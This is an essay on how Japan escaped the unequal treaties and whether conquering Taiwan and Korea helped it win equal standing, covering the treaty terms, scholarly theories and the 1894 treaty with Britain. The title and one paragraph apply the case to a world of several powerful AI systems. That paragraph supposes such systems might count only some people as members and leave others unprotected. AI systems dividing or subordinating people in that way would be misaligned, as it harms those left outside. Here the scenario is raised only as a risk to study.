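# Japan's colonies in Taiwan and Korea as a route to great-power status, and what the case suggests about human standing among AI systems

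## Japan under the unequal treaties and the question its rise poses

In about fifty years Japan went from signing treaties within sight of foreign warships to being a great power, meaning a state that the strongest states consult and bargain with as one of themselves. Zachmann (2014) points out in *Does Europe Include Japan?* that no other non-Western state became a great power in this period. The treaties, which Japan signed with Western governments between 1858 and 1869, kept it from trying their citizens and from setting its own import duties. Japanese critics later called them the unequal treaties. Japan got rid of the foreign courts on its soil in 1899, became Britain's ally in 1902, won a war against Russia in 1905 and regained control of its import duties in 1911.

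Japan built an empire over the same years. It took Taiwan from China in 1895. In 1905 it made Korea a protectorate, a country that keeps its own ruler while another state controls its foreign affairs, and in 1910 it annexed Korea. The overlap raises the question of whether dominating its neighbours helped Japan gain equal standing with the Western powers. Standing here means that states able to override Japan's interests and agreements respect them.

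### What the treaties took

Commodore Matthew Perry brought an American squadron to Japan in 1853 and returned in 1854 to sign a treaty. It opened two ports to ships in need of shelter and supplies but did not provide for trade. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) recounts how Townsend Harris, the American consul, used reports of Britain's war in China to press the Japanese for concessions. On 29 July 1858 he signed a commercial treaty that set the pattern for the British, French and other treaties.

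Together these agreements created the treaty-port system. Foreigners could live, lease land and trade in a few named harbours such as Yokohama and Nagasaki, and from most of them could travel no more than ten *ri* (about 24 miles) inland. The Harris treaty, transcribed in "The World and Japan" Database as the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, has fourteen articles, and the later quarrel was mainly about two of them.

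Under Article VI, American consular courts tried Americans who committed offences against Japanese, and applied American law. This arrangement, called extraterritoriality, made foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of the local courts. The case of Michael Moss, a British resident of Yokohama, shows how it worked under the matching British treaty. In 1860 Japanese officers caught Moss shooting a wild goose outside the settlement and handled him roughly. They could not try him, and no Japanese judge took part in the proceedings that followed. The British consular court fined him 1,000 dollars and ordered his deportation. Rutherford Alcock, the British minister, thought this far too lenient and added three months in jail. Moss served five days, got away to Hong Kong, sued Alcock there for wrongful imprisonment and won 2,000 dollars.

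Article IV took away Japan's tariff autonomy, its right to set its own import duties. Japan could charge Americans no more than the rates in an appendix to the treaty, but the treaty did not limit US duties on Japanese goods. Under the British version, most imports were taxed at 20 per cent and liquor at 35, while cotton and woollen cloth, which British manufacturers most wanted to sell, were taxed at 5. In 1862 Japanese envoys in London needed British consent to delay the opening of more ports, and in return they agreed, among other things, to cut the duty on glassware from 20 per cent to 5.

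Four years later, nearly all the other duties fell too. The preamble to the *Tariff Convention*, in "The World and Japan" Database, records that the Japanese government had promised in writing in November 1865, while the foreign representatives were visiting Osaka, to revise the tariff on a general basis of 5 per cent. The parties signed on 25 June 1866, and the new rates took effect at Yokohama six days later, without waiting for ratification. Japan lost revenue and could no longer protect new industries with higher duties.

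The currency clause did its harm faster. It let foreign coins pass in Japan for the same weight of Japanese coins of the same metal. Gold was worth roughly fifteen times its weight in silver abroad, but only five to ten times in Japan. A merchant could therefore exchange silver dollars for Japanese silver coins, use those to buy Japanese gold coins, and sell the gold abroad for roughly one and a half to three times the outlay. Some merchants applied under invented names to get more Japanese silver. The price gap closed fairly soon, but the limits on courts and tariffs lasted for decades.

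The shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan until 1868, hardly resisted the consular courts. Cortazzi, in *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, a review of Christopher Roberts's history of those courts, explains that Japanese officials wanted as little to do with foreigners as possible, and that letting consuls deal with their own nationals reduced the risk of an incident that would bring in a foreign navy. Foreigners wanted the courts because Japan had no properly published criminal or civil code, its rules varied from one lord's domain to the next, and its officials commonly tortured suspects.

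The new government that took power in the emperor's name in 1868 saw the same clauses as an infringement of sovereignty. Under the Harris treaty, it could ask for changes from July 1872, but commissioners from both sides had to agree on them, and Japan had no right to end the arrangement on its own. The most-favoured-nation clause was a further obstacle because it automatically gave each treaty power any benefit that Japan granted to another. In 1873 Italy was ready to give up some of its protection from Japanese jurisdiction if its traders could reach the silk markets inland, but the other powers pressed it to withdraw. When Japan offered Americans similar terms in 1878, the others answered that they would claim the same access to the interior and concede nothing on jurisdiction, so Japan would have had to open the interior to every treaty power to gain some jurisdiction over Americans alone.

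The evidence suggests that foreign courts treated Japanese litigants more fairly than Japanese opinion held at the time. The most bitter case began in October 1886, when the British steamer *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. All 25 Japanese passengers drowned, while the captain and most of the European crew survived. A British consular court cleared the captain. After a public outcry, the Japanese government brought charges in the higher British court at Yokohama, which sentenced him to three months in prison but awarded the families no compensation. Yet Gray (1985), in *Review of The Justice of the Western Consular Courts*, reports the historian Richard Chang's estimate that consular courts heard about 3,500 cases between Japanese complainants and foreigners in forty years. Historians have tended to judge the whole system by five notorious ones. Roberts also found that British courts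 worked hard to be fair, although local assessors sometimes favoured British litigants. His evidence covers the British courts, and several other powers lacked the means or the will to run theirs properly. Japan's main grievance, that it could not try a foreigner even for a death on its own coast, would have remained however fair the consuls were.

### The standard of civilization

Western governments justified the treaties by the standard of civilization, a nineteenth-century measure of law, government and conduct that European states used to decide which countries to treat as equals. Britain in particular long refused to renegotiate, arguing that Japan had not yet met the standard.

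The fullest list of what the test required comes from Gerrit Gong's 1984 book, which Prott (1987) summarises in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*. A civilized state protected life, property and freedom of trade and religion, above all for foreigners. It had a working bureaucracy and some capacity to defend itself. It followed international law, including the laws of war, and had courts and published codes that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. It maintained permanent diplomatic relations. The fifth and loosest requirement was to broadly follow the accepted practices of civilized states, which ruled out slavery and polygamy, for example.

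The list does not include colonies, but a state might display several of its items by fighting a war according to the rules or by administering a territory. Gong also noticed that the reasoning was circular, since the norms were those of liberal Europe and Europeans held that a country was uncivilized because it did not follow them. Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, goes further and treats the language of civilization as so vague that it served as cover for power politics, though Japan still made full use of it.

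The foreign merchants in Japan certainly kept changing the standard they expected it to meet. In 1881, after Japan had begun drafting Western-style legal codes, the *Japan Gazette* of Yokohama objected that Englishmen could not submit to a system without juries. In 1892 a former Yokohama lawyer told a congress in London that Japan could not count as a fully modern state until it gave up the Japanese language. These were the views of a small community (1,127 British residents in 1881) defending its privileges. By then, a number of British and American diplomats privately thought the treaty system was out of date.

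Passing the test meant entry to what scholars call international society, a group of states that accept common rules and institutions for their relations. Shogo Suzuki describes this society as two-faced because its members cooperated with one another but used coercion to bring "civilization" to everyone else. A newcomer could learn to do both, and in the early 1870s Japan tried to obtain an unequal treaty from China. It failed because it had too little military force to make a credible threat. In 1876 it succeeded with Korea, where Japanese residents gained the same immunity from local courts that Japan resented foreigners having in Japan.

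### The order that Japan's neighbours belonged to

Korea already belonged to a different system, the tributary order centred on China. For centuries, neighbouring rulers had sent missions with gifts to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank. In return, he confirmed their titles and gave them chances to trade. They mostly governed themselves. Korea's kings, for example, sent regular missions to Beijing but ran their own country. The Ryukyu Kingdom, on the island chain south-west of Japan, had paid tribute to China since the late fourteenth century and continued to do so after a Japanese domain conquered it in 1609, so its kings answered to two superiors. The shoguns kept Japan outside the order because they would not accept Chinese supremacy. European international law distinguished sovereign countries from dependencies, but Korea and the Ryukyus were in some respects both. Japan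 could exploit the uncertainty about their status, first by absorbing the Ryukyus and then by disputing China's claims over Korea.

### Dates, 1853 to 1924

The table lists changes in Japan's standing, including refusals, beside its actions towards its neighbours. Zachmann dates Japan's attempt to get an unequal treaty from China to 1871, while Cortazzi and colleagues date it to 1872.

| Date | Japan's standing with the Western powers | Japan's actions towards its neighbours |
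|---|---|---|
| 1853–54 | Perry arrives; first treaty with the United States | – |
| 1858 | Commercial treaties bring consular courts and fixed duties | – |
| 1866 | Tariff convention lowers duties to a general 5 per cent | – |
| 1871–72 | Japan begins to seek revision of the treaties | Seeks an unequal treaty with China and fails |
| 1874 | – | Sends a military expedition to Taiwan |
| 1876 | – | Obtains an unequal treaty from Korea |
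| 1879 | – | Annexes the Ryukyu Kingdom |
| 1894 | Britain agrees on 16 July to give up its consular courts | Goes to war with China, with the first naval battle on 25 July |
| 1895 | Russia, France and Germany make Japan return the Liaodong peninsula to China | Takes Taiwan and the Pescadores islands from China |
| 1899 | Revised treaties take effect and consular courts close | – |
| 1902 | Alliance with Britain | – |
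| 1904–05 | Victory over Russia; Britain renews the alliance | Makes Korea a protectorate |
| 1907 | Takes part in the second Hague Peace Conference | Takes control of Korea's internal affairs and forces its emperor to abdicate |
| 1910 | – | Annexes Korea |
| 1911 | Recovers tariff autonomy | – |
| 1914–15 | Fights Germany on the Allied side | Seizes German holdings in Shandong; presses the Twenty-One Demands on China |
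| 1919 | Joins the Paris Peace Conference; fails to get a racial equality clause into the League of Nations Covenant | Suppresses the independence movement in Korea |
| 1922 | Accepts limits on its navy; the powers agree to end the British alliance | Agrees to return Shandong to China |
| 1924 | The United States bars Japanese immigrants | – |

### Three strengths of the claim

"Domination helped Japan win equal treatment" can mean at least three things, and they stand or fall on different evidence.

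The mildest version of the claim is that domination helped Japan reach equality, which it might have reached without colonies, only later or on worse terms. Supporting this would require proof that Western governments gave weight to Japan's rule over other people when they decided to treat it as an equal. Showing that the two coincided is not enough, because the war that won Taiwan also displayed a modern fleet. If the fleet was what impressed British ministers, possession of the island may have added little.

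A stronger version of the claim is that a state could gain acceptance just by subduing its neighbours, whatever its laws or the race of its people. Any conquering state that the powers still treated as inferior counts against this, as does any inequality Japan still faced once it had an empire.

The strongest claim about what equality with the Western powers required is that no non-Western state could have gained it without dominating others. A state that shed its unequal treaties and held no colonies would be a counterexample, at least as far as the treaties go. An early concession to Japan itself might be another. The obvious candidate is the British treaty of July 1894, although by then Japan had already annexed the Ryukyus and forced a treaty on Korea.

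Domination could have been necessary for equal treatment without being sufficient, or could have helped without being either. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners, found an ally, regained control of its tariffs and joined the councils of the powers at different dates, and its emigrants never got equal treatment in this period. Colonies may have mattered a good deal for one of these and hardly at all for another, so we have to consider each separately when judging whether domination was necessary, sufficient or merely helpful.

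The case bears on the hope that people might be safe among several powerful AI systems if those systems checked one another and none could dominate. A balance among strong parties may protect only those whom the strong count as members. The powers that balanced one another in East Asia left Korea to Japan. If AI systems drew a similar line between members and outsiders, some people might try to become members by helping to subordinate the rest.

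## Theories of why conquest might earn recognition

If dominating its neighbours helped Japan win equal treatment, Western governments must have had some reason to count it in Japan's favour. The fullest account of that possible reason is Suzuki (2005), *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, a doctoral thesis on the years from the 1860s to 1895. Suzuki began by asking why China and Japan, which had fought only a handful of times in twelve centuries, most recently in the 1590s, went to war in 1894 and repeatedly after that. Historians usually answered that Japan had learned expansion from the West. Suzuki asked what exactly Japan had learned, and why China, which the same Western powers had reached earlier, had not learned it too.

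### One society, two sets of rules

Suzuki's answer starts from the two standards that international society applied. "Civilized" members owed one another respect for their territory and independence, and they used diplomacy, international law and the balance of power to keep some order among themselves. Suzuki presents this as an ideal type, since by the 1870s the great powers saw one another as dangerous rivals. But they did not accept, even in principle, that they owed the same respect to people they considered uncivilized.

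In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage zones. In his view, civilized nations owed full political recognition to one another, partial recognition to barbarous countries, and to savages only recognition as human beings. He assigned partial recognition to Persia, China, Siam and Japan.

The same institutions worked differently for members and outsiders. Among members, a treaty was a promise between equals. In East Africa, the British colonial agent Frederick Lugard admitted that his company's treaty with a Kikuyu chief was "an utter fraud", which no man who understood it would sign. European governments still collected such treaties, because a rival could challenge a claim that lacked one. The balance of power also worked differently for outsiders. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, and in later bargains over spheres of influence, the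 powers kept their competition for Africa from turning into war with one another, but they did not protect Africans from any of the powers.

Suzuki next claims that civilized states, especially great powers, thought they had a right and even a duty to civilize others, by force if necessary. Some critics of empire agreed. The English economist John A. Hobson attacked imperialism as a search for places to invest surplus capital, yet he accepted that civilized governments could legitimately take control of "lower races" if they did it for the good of civilization and of the people they ruled. Talk of civilizing was often a cover for plunder, most notoriously in the Belgian king's Congo, but Suzuki follows the historian Michael Adas in thinking that many defenders of empire believed what they said.

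### An applicant with two parts to play

A country counted as civilized only if the states already recognized as civilized judged it so, and it had to give them evidence. Japan dealt mainly with Britain, France, Russia and the United States. The three European powers all had empires, and the United States took the Philippines in 1898. Suzuki borrows from sociology the idea of role taking, in which a newcomer learns a group's expectations by adopting its members' point of view. The sociologist Michael Schwalbe suggested that people may do this more accurately when the others hold power over them. On this reasoning, Japan learned how the great powers treated one another and how they treated everyone else, and it copied both.

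China complicates the argument. Its leaders also noticed the double rules and bought modern weapons, but they wanted to strengthen China to keep the West at a distance, which Suzuki calls strategic learning. Japan moved on to what he calls emulative learning, where a state starts to see itself and others as the members do. Suzuki attributes the difference partly to Japan having seen how resistance had harmed China, and partly to its new leaders, who had overthrown the old regime and had fewer vested interests to placate. He also takes up a suggestion by the historian Yamamuro Shin'ichi that the Chinese order had room for only one state at the top, usually China, while the European order had ranks that Japan could climb.

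Abroad, this required Japan to replace the blurred relationships of the tributary order with borders and treaties, so it absorbed the Ryukyu Kingdom and urged Korea to renounce its ties to China. Japan also had to bring "civilization" to people it now classed as backward, as it said it was doing when it sent troops to Taiwan in 1874. In Suzuki's image, the European powers were the audience and Japan's Asian neighbours were often props. The neighbours' opinion of Japan mattered little to the performance, but China took Japan's behaviour as an attack on its own order, and the two countries moved towards war over Korea.

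This is the source of the demonstration argument, the claim that Japan took colonies partly to prove itself civilized and was accepted partly for that reason. Suzuki's evidence is mostly about why Japan took colonies. To find out whether taking them helped Japan gain acceptance, we would need to look at what Western governments thought of it, and his study stops in 1895, before Japan had obtained most of what it wanted from them.

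He also writes that Japanese imperialism had many causes, and that joining European international society was only one of them. He does not apply his account to the conquests of the 1930s and 1940s.

Several European states had no colonies, yet nobody called them uncivilized, which counts against the theory. Suzuki replies that some lacked the means for civilizing missions, that Europeans took even these states' superiority over Asians and Africans for granted, and that many of them were willing to sign unequal treaties with non-European countries. This seems right, but it changes the claim, because ruling others now looks more like part of a great power's role than a condition of ordinary membership. Perhaps Japan had to offer stronger proof than Switzerland because Europeans already doubted that Japan was civilized. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the two sets of rules alone.

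### Entry by following the rules

The older, simpler account implies that Japan could have qualified for recognition without conquest. Gerrit Gong argued that a non-European country entered international society by meeting the standard of civilization, and he followed Japan's progress through its legal codes, its diplomatic service and its adoption of international law. Tomoko Okagaki's *The Logic of Conformity* (2013) has a similar implication, since it explains Japan's entry by its conformity to the established rules and institutions of the sovereign-state system.

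Gong acknowledged that Japan treated its neighbours badly. He thought it extracted concessions from China and Korea for selfish reasons, and perhaps also because it felt it should lead the rest of Asia in becoming strong enough to resist the West. Suzuki finds this explanation inadequate because selfishness alone doesn't explain why Japan used consular courts and unequal treaties, or why it began doing so only after it had met the Western powers. Suzuki (2005), in *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society*, makes the broader complaint that scholars who describe international society as a force for order have paid little attention to how the non-Europeans who joined it saw things.

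Gong and Suzuki also disagree about what Japanese leaders understood. According to Gong, Japan took the standard of civilization too much at face value. It did what the rules required, but in 1895 Russia, France and Germany forced it to return the Liaodong peninsula to China, then demanded Chinese territory for themselves. In his account, this convinced the Japanese that only force counted in the end. Suzuki argues that they had known about the two sets of rules for decades.

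The dates support Suzuki on this point. Japan had already forced an unequal treaty on Korea and annexed the Ryukyus by 1879, so its disappointment in 1895 cannot explain why it began coercing its neighbours. That disappointment may still have made Japan rely more heavily on force.

But the dates do not rule out conformity in general. European law had little room for a kingdom with two overlords, so a government that wanted a proper sovereign state would have had to settle who owned the Ryukyus, whether or not it felt any duty to civilize the islanders. Still, the desire for a clear border does not explain why Japan claimed the islands, since giving them up would also have made the border clear.

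### Four Japanese texts

Two of the Japanese texts usually cited are by Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the best-known liberal writers of the period, who had sailed to the United States in 1860 and did much to introduce Western institutions to Japanese readers. In *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875), he ranked Europe and the United States as the most civilized, Turkey, China and Japan as half-civilized, and Africa and Australia as savage. He said that people all over the world accepted this ranking and that it rested on fact.

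The ranking was humbling for Japanese readers, and it resembles Lorimer's scheme closely enough to show that Fukuzawa had absorbed European categories. It does not imply that any country should conquer another, since someone who accepts it could conclude instead that Japan should build schools.

Ten years later, in 1885, Fukuzawa published the essay known as "Leave Asia". He had contacts with a group of Korean reformers who took Japan as their model. They had tried to seize power in 1884 and failed, and their leaders had fled to Japan. Fukuzawa argued that Japan should leave the ranks of Asia and join Western civilization. It did not need to give China and Korea special treatment as neighbours, and should deal with them as Western countries did.

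Scholars disagree about how far Fukuzawa's essay endorsed conquest. Nishikawa Nagao reads it as accepting conquest and intervention, and as a theory of colonialism in which civilization is something to export. Suzuki agrees that the essay shows Fukuzawa accepting the civilized states' privileges, but notes that Fukuzawa was inconsistent about whether force could spread civilization, citing Hilary Conroy's earlier history of the seizure of Korea. The wording allows both readings, since "as Western countries did" could mean anything from sending a consul to annexing the country. The timing also matters. Fukuzawa's Korean friends had just lost, so he might have been giving up on Korea more than planning to rule it.

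This essay is also in tension with the demonstration argument. Fukuzawa was embarrassed by Japan's neighbours and plainly cared what Westerners thought, which fits the idea of a European audience. But his remedy was for Japan to dissociate itself from China and Korea, and governing Korea would not do that.

Hanabusa Yoshimoto, Japan's minister to Russia in 1884 and previously its minister to Korea, came closer to recommending a civilizing mission. In a memorandum to the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, he asked whether the most civilized Asians should join the Europeans in developing barbarous lands and guiding savages to enlightenment, or resist the advancing West instead. The historian Tsuda Takako believes that Hanabusa's view was close to the government's own, given his work in Korea.

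But Hanabusa had a more immediate reason for writing. France was fighting China over Vietnam, and he wanted Japan to occupy Taiwan before the French could. Suzuki answers that the memorandum puts the choice about Japan's role ahead of the strategic advice. That is a fair reading of how Hanabusa arranged his argument, though officials often open with a grand principle before asking for what they want. The memorandum is evidence for both Suzuki's theory and a security explanation.

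In 1887 Inoue wrote that Japan must make both its empire and its people European in style, and so create a new European-style empire in Asia. Only in this way, he argued, could it reach equality with Western countries in its treaties. Of the four texts, this one is the most directly connected to the unequal treaties, and at first sight it looks like the missing proof.

The word "empire" is misleading, though. Japan called itself an empire long before it ruled Taiwan or Korea, and Inoue wanted to remake "our empire", meaning Japan. He was well known for promoting European ways at home, and he was trying to revise the treaties at the time. Nothing in the passage implies that Japan needed a colony, so it supports Gong and Okagaki at least as well as it supports Suzuki.

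Suzuki doubts that these men used the language of civilizing others to justify taking territory they wanted anyway. He argues that they were people of their time and could not simply step outside ideas that nearly everyone around them held. Hanabusa was advising his own foreign minister and Fukuzawa was addressing the Japanese public, so neither was writing to impress Europe, which supports Suzuki's view.

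Someone can sincerely believe that Japan should civilize Korea without thinking that Europeans will reward Japan for it. The demonstration argument depends on that second belief, which is hard to find in these four texts. Fukuzawa supplies the ranking and the anxiety about Western opinion, Hanabusa the civilizing mission, and Inoue the hope of equal treaties. Suzuki connects these ideas. He may well be right to, since people do not always write down the obvious, but the connection is an inference that needs support from the records of particular episodes.

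### Security, trade and politics at home

A Japanese general would instead have said that Japan wanted Korea for its own security. In 1890 Yamagata Aritomo, an army leader who was then prime minister, distinguished Japan's line of sovereignty, its actual border, from a "line of interest" beyond it, which took in places whose fate affected the border's safety. He had Korea in mind. *The Background of the National-Defense Strategy Conversion in Japan* (Muranaka, 2004) traces the country's offensive strategy back to this idea, although the government formally adopted such a strategy only in 1907. The paper attributes the idea to Korea's importance to Japan's defence and to the influence of Lorenz von Stein, a professor in Vienna who used the German word *Interessensphäre*, or sphere of interest.

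This explanation does not depend on recognition, because a government that feared a hostile power in Korea would have wanted control there even if no Western diplomat ever found out. Suzuki objects to explanations from insecurity in general because fear depends on relationships. The United States would not be alarmed if Britain built more weapons, and China and Japan had lived beside each other for centuries without many wars. This objection counts against the theory that all states always fear one another. It counts less against an explanation based on Yamagata's fears, since he was worried about a particular peninsula at a time when European empires were advancing across Asia.

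Still, Yamagata's concept had European origins, and Japan may have learned from the great powers to feel insecure about territory beyond its borders. If so, the security and emulation explanations overlap, and evidence that Japanese leaders talked about defence does not rule out that they also wanted Japan to look like a great power.

Trade and migration also encouraged conquest. In *The Abacus and the Sword*, a study of Japan's takeover of Korea, the historian Peter Duus describes a political and an economic process that reinforced each other. Japanese leaders tried to build a stable group of Korean collaborators who would reform their country and help Japan in return for position or protection. When that failed, the leaders decided to take full control. Meanwhile, large numbers of Japanese traders and settlers went to Korea to make money, and each increase in Japan's political influence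 opened new opportunities for them.

This account is attractive because it includes people who were not thinking about international society at all. A merchant selling cloth in Korea had no need to impress the British Foreign Office. The account also allows for muddle. If Japan was trying to impress Europe, it improvised much of the effort. The blogger ahorbinski quotes Duus's judgement that the record shows "much greater tentativeness in Japanese policy" than appears in histories that draw a straight line from the first approaches to Korea to annexation. He calls Korea a laboratory in which Japan's leaders tried out different models of imperialism.

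But Duus only partly disagrees with Suzuki. He sees Western expansion as both the model and the context for what Japan did, and the drive for empire as part of a larger effort to become the West's economic, diplomatic and strategic equal. He differs from Suzuki on how much the wish for equality explains: he thinks it made empire appealing to Japanese leaders, but that they ended up governing Korea in particular because of the day-to-day interaction of officials and traders.

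The remaining possible explanation is domestic politics. The government that took power in 1868 had abolished the old domains and faced many angry samurai, the former warrior class. Kido Takayoshi, one of its leading members, once proposed invading Korea to divert their discontent, but by 1873 he had changed his mind and wanted to deal with problems at home first. A dispute that year over sending troops to Korea split the government. Saigō Takamori and Etō Shinpei resigned, and both later joined samurai rebellions. Historians still disagree about whether Saigō wanted a war or was trying to prevent one.

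Some historians treat the 1874 expedition to Taiwan as a similar safety valve for unrest at home. Unrest may explain the expedition's timing, but it doesn't reliably predict how a government will respond. Kido cited the same unrest first as a reason to invade Korea and then as a reason not to. Unrest also cannot explain why Japan, having decided to use force abroad, took such care with the language of international law. Suzuki, citing the historian John Dower, also worries that explaining the empire by the peculiarities of Japanese society draws attention away from how much it resembled the empires of Britain and France, whose societies were supposedly quite different.

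### What each theory predicts

The explanations based on security, trade and domestic politics are about why Japan expanded. Gong's theory is about why the powers accepted it, and the demonstration argument is meant to explain both. Yamagata could therefore be right about Japan's motives even if Suzuki's audience was impressed. For example, Japan might have taken Korea out of fear of Russia, and British ministers might then have admired how it governed Korea.

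Another theory, the exchange argument, is that Japan and the powers recognized each other's possessions as a trade. This theory doesn't require anyone to be impressed, since a government could make such a trade with a country whose conduct it despised. Alexis Dudden's legal history of Korea's annexation bears on this possibility.

The theories imply different things about the order of events, the private views of the governments that recognized Japan, and what those governments gained by doing so. The table pairs each explanation of motive with the kind of recognition that would most naturally go with it.

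| Theory | What should come first | What recognizing governments should say in private | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal conformity | New codes and courts, then recognition, with or without colonies | Whether Japanese courts are fit to try their citizens | Safety, access and trade for their citizens in Japan |
| Demonstration | Conquest or orderly rule over others, then recognition | That Japan's treatment of its neighbours shows it is civilized | Nothing specific, since the evidence persuades them |
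| Exchange | Both sides' recognition at about the same time | Which possessions each will leave alone | Japan's acceptance of their own colonies |
| Security | A threat near Japan, then expansion; recognition follows military strength | Fleets, ports and common enemies | Military help, or a promise to stay out of a war |
| Trade and settlers | Merchants and migrants, then political control | Tariffs, markets and investments | Commercial access to places Japan controls |
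| Domestic politics | A crisis in Japan, then expansion; recognition keeps its own timetable | Little about Japan's subjects, perhaps something about its stability | Nothing in particular |

The order of events is the easiest of these to check, and it can rule out some explanations. Japanese rule in Taiwan cannot have caused a concession that Britain made before that rule began. The order of events is much less useful for working out which theory is right, because a single event may fit several theories. For example, a gain in standing soon after the war of 1894–95 would fit half the rows in the table.

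The art critic Okakura Tenshin wrote in *The Book of Tea* (1906) that Westerners had thought Japan uncivilized while it practised the arts of peace, and began calling it civilized when it started slaughtering thousands in Manchuria. He was being bitter, and one sentence from a critic is weak evidence of how foreign ministries thought. But if he was right, Japan won respect through its ability to win battles. That fits the security row much better than the demonstration row, since it has little to do with governing a colony well.

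Private papers are much better evidence than public compliments of why Japan earned recognition, especially where officials were arguing with one another and had to give reasons. Diplomats give compliments freely once they have decided to sign something. Silence is harder to interpret. If the duty to civilize was as widely accepted as Suzuki says, a British minister may have seen no need to mention it. But an exchange ought to leave traces, because each side would want to know exactly what the other had promised.

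## The 1894 treaty with Britain: equality on paper before any colony

On 16 July 1894 Britain agreed to close its consular courts in Japan. Japan did not acquire Taiwan, usually counted as its first colony, until the following April, so how it governed the island cannot have persuaded British ministers.

### What the two governments signed

The Earl of Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, and Aoki Shūzō, Japan's envoy, signed a treaty of twenty-two articles, with a protocol and a list of import duties. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*. Japan had wanted for two decades to end British jurisdiction on its territory. Under Article XX, that jurisdiction would end "absolutely and without notice" on the day the treaty took effect, and Japanese courts would take over.

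In return, Japan opened its interior. Articles I and III let British subjects travel, live and trade anywhere in the country. British subjects could own houses and factories but only lease land. Japanese subjects got the same rights in Britain. The foreign settlements in the treaty ports would become ordinary parts of Japanese towns.

Under Article XXI, the treaty could not take effect for at least five years, and Japan had to give a year's notice, which it could do after four years. UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*, the official British record, gives 17 July 1899 as the date the treaty came into force, about as early as the article allowed. Japan agreed that until then it would issue British subjects passports for any part of the country, valid for up to a year. It also agreed to join the international conventions on industrial property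 and copyright before the British courts closed.

The delay had a legal purpose. Paine explains in *The Impact of the Sino-Japanese War (1894–5) on Russian Foreign Policy* that British extraterritoriality was to end once Japan's new civil code came into effect. Britain was therefore promising to trust a legal system that Japan had not quite finished.

### The inequalities that remained

Japan did not regain its tariff autonomy. The list of duties capped Japan's rates on the main British exports at 10 per cent for cotton and woollen cloth, 8 per cent for yarn, and 5 per cent for rails, pig iron and cement. The rates for cloth were about double those of 1866, so Japan gained revenue. It could also apply its own general tariff to goods not on the list, although Britain could claim any lower rate that Japan gave another country. No matching list covered Japanese goods entering Britain.

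Some smaller privileges survived too. British ships could keep carrying cargo between most of Japan's open ports while the treaty lasted. Foreigners who held perpetual leases in the old settlements kept them on the existing terms, and a dispute over these leases later went to international arbitration. Article XIX excluded India, Canada, Newfoundland, the Cape, Natal, New Zealand and the six Australian colonies unless Britain gave notice within two years that they wished to join. Japanese subjects' new freedom to live in British territory therefore did not automatically extend to Canada or Australia.

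Japan could end this treaty, unlike those of 1858. Once it had been in force for eleven years, either side could give twelve months' notice to end it. According to UK Parliament records, Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910, eleven years to the day after the treaty came into force. The fixed duties lapsed with the treaty in July 1911.

Japan's empire did not bring forward the earliest date at which it could free itself from the British tariff. Japan ruled both Taiwan and Korea when it recovered its tariff autonomy, but Japan and Britain had settled that date in 1894, before Japan had either colony. The empire may still have helped, since a weaker Japan might have had to accept new limits in the next treaty.

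### Why Britain agreed after refusing for so long

Japan had been seeking treaty revision since the early 1870s. The treaty powers usually bargained as a bloc, and Kayaoglu notes in *Legal Imperialism* that they presented a united front at a conference in Tokyo in 1882. A few years later, forty-four Western consular courts were operating in Japan's treaty ports.

Opposition at home also blocked several attempts to revise the treaties. As a compromise, Japanese foreign ministers offered to appoint foreign judges to Japanese courts, which many Japanese found nearly as humiliating as the consular courts. Protests defeated one such plan in 1887. In 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at the foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, who lost a leg and left office soon afterwards.

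Meanwhile, Japan was removing Britain's stated reason for refusing. It issued a penal code and a code of criminal procedure in 1880, set up a cabinet in 1885, introduced Western-style civil service examinations in 1887 and adopted a constitution in 1889. The Diet, its new parliament, first met in 1890. Paine believes these reforms convinced Britain that Japan would soon meet the conditions for full legal equality.

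Kayaoglu's more general argument for why law mattered is that power alone does not explain where Western states held extraterritorial rights. European states never imposed extraterritoriality in Latin America, even though their merchants complained of lawlessness there and their consuls lobbied for legal immunity. Yet Belgium and Switzerland, which were too weak to impose anything on China or the Ottoman Empire, had extraterritorial rights in both. Kayaoglu infers that Western governments were sorting countries by whether they counted as civilized.

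In *Schattenboxen*, Berchtold (2011) summarises the book's argument that Western states gave up their courts in a country once it had codified its law and set up a hierarchy of courts across its whole territory. Berchtold agrees that Japan fits this pattern better than China or the Ottoman Empire. But he thinks each country succeeded for its own reasons, and that an explanation that plays down strategy and power will be unsatisfying.

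The British records support his account. *Relationship with Distance* (Yu Suzuki, 2015) reconstructs the negotiations from government archives and private papers in both countries. (Yu Suzuki is not Shogo Suzuki, who argued that international society had two faces.) Japan reopened the talks in July 1893 and approached Britain before any other Western country. Its draft asked for the unconditional end of consular jurisdiction in return for access to Japan's interior.

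The timing looked bad for a treaty with Britain. In November 1892 a Japanese warship, the *Chishima*, collided with the *Ravenna*, a steamer owned by the British company P&O. The consular court at Yokohama blamed P&O but would not award all the compensation Japan wanted. When the Japanese government appealed, the British court in Shanghai blamed the Japanese ship instead. Opposition parties in the Diet attacked the government for failing to hold the company accountable. In November 1893 a mob attacked the chaplain of the British legation.

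Many of the activists did not want the treaty that Japan was now seeking. They distrusted foreigners so much that they preferred to keep the unequal treaties, which at least confined foreigners to the ports. British officials wondered whether it was safe to put their citizens under Japanese jurisdiction, and whether the prime minister, Itō Hirobumi, could withstand the Diet. Aoki advised his government to show that it would not give way to the agitators. At the end of December, when the lower house took up a bill criticising treaty revision, the government dissolved the house.

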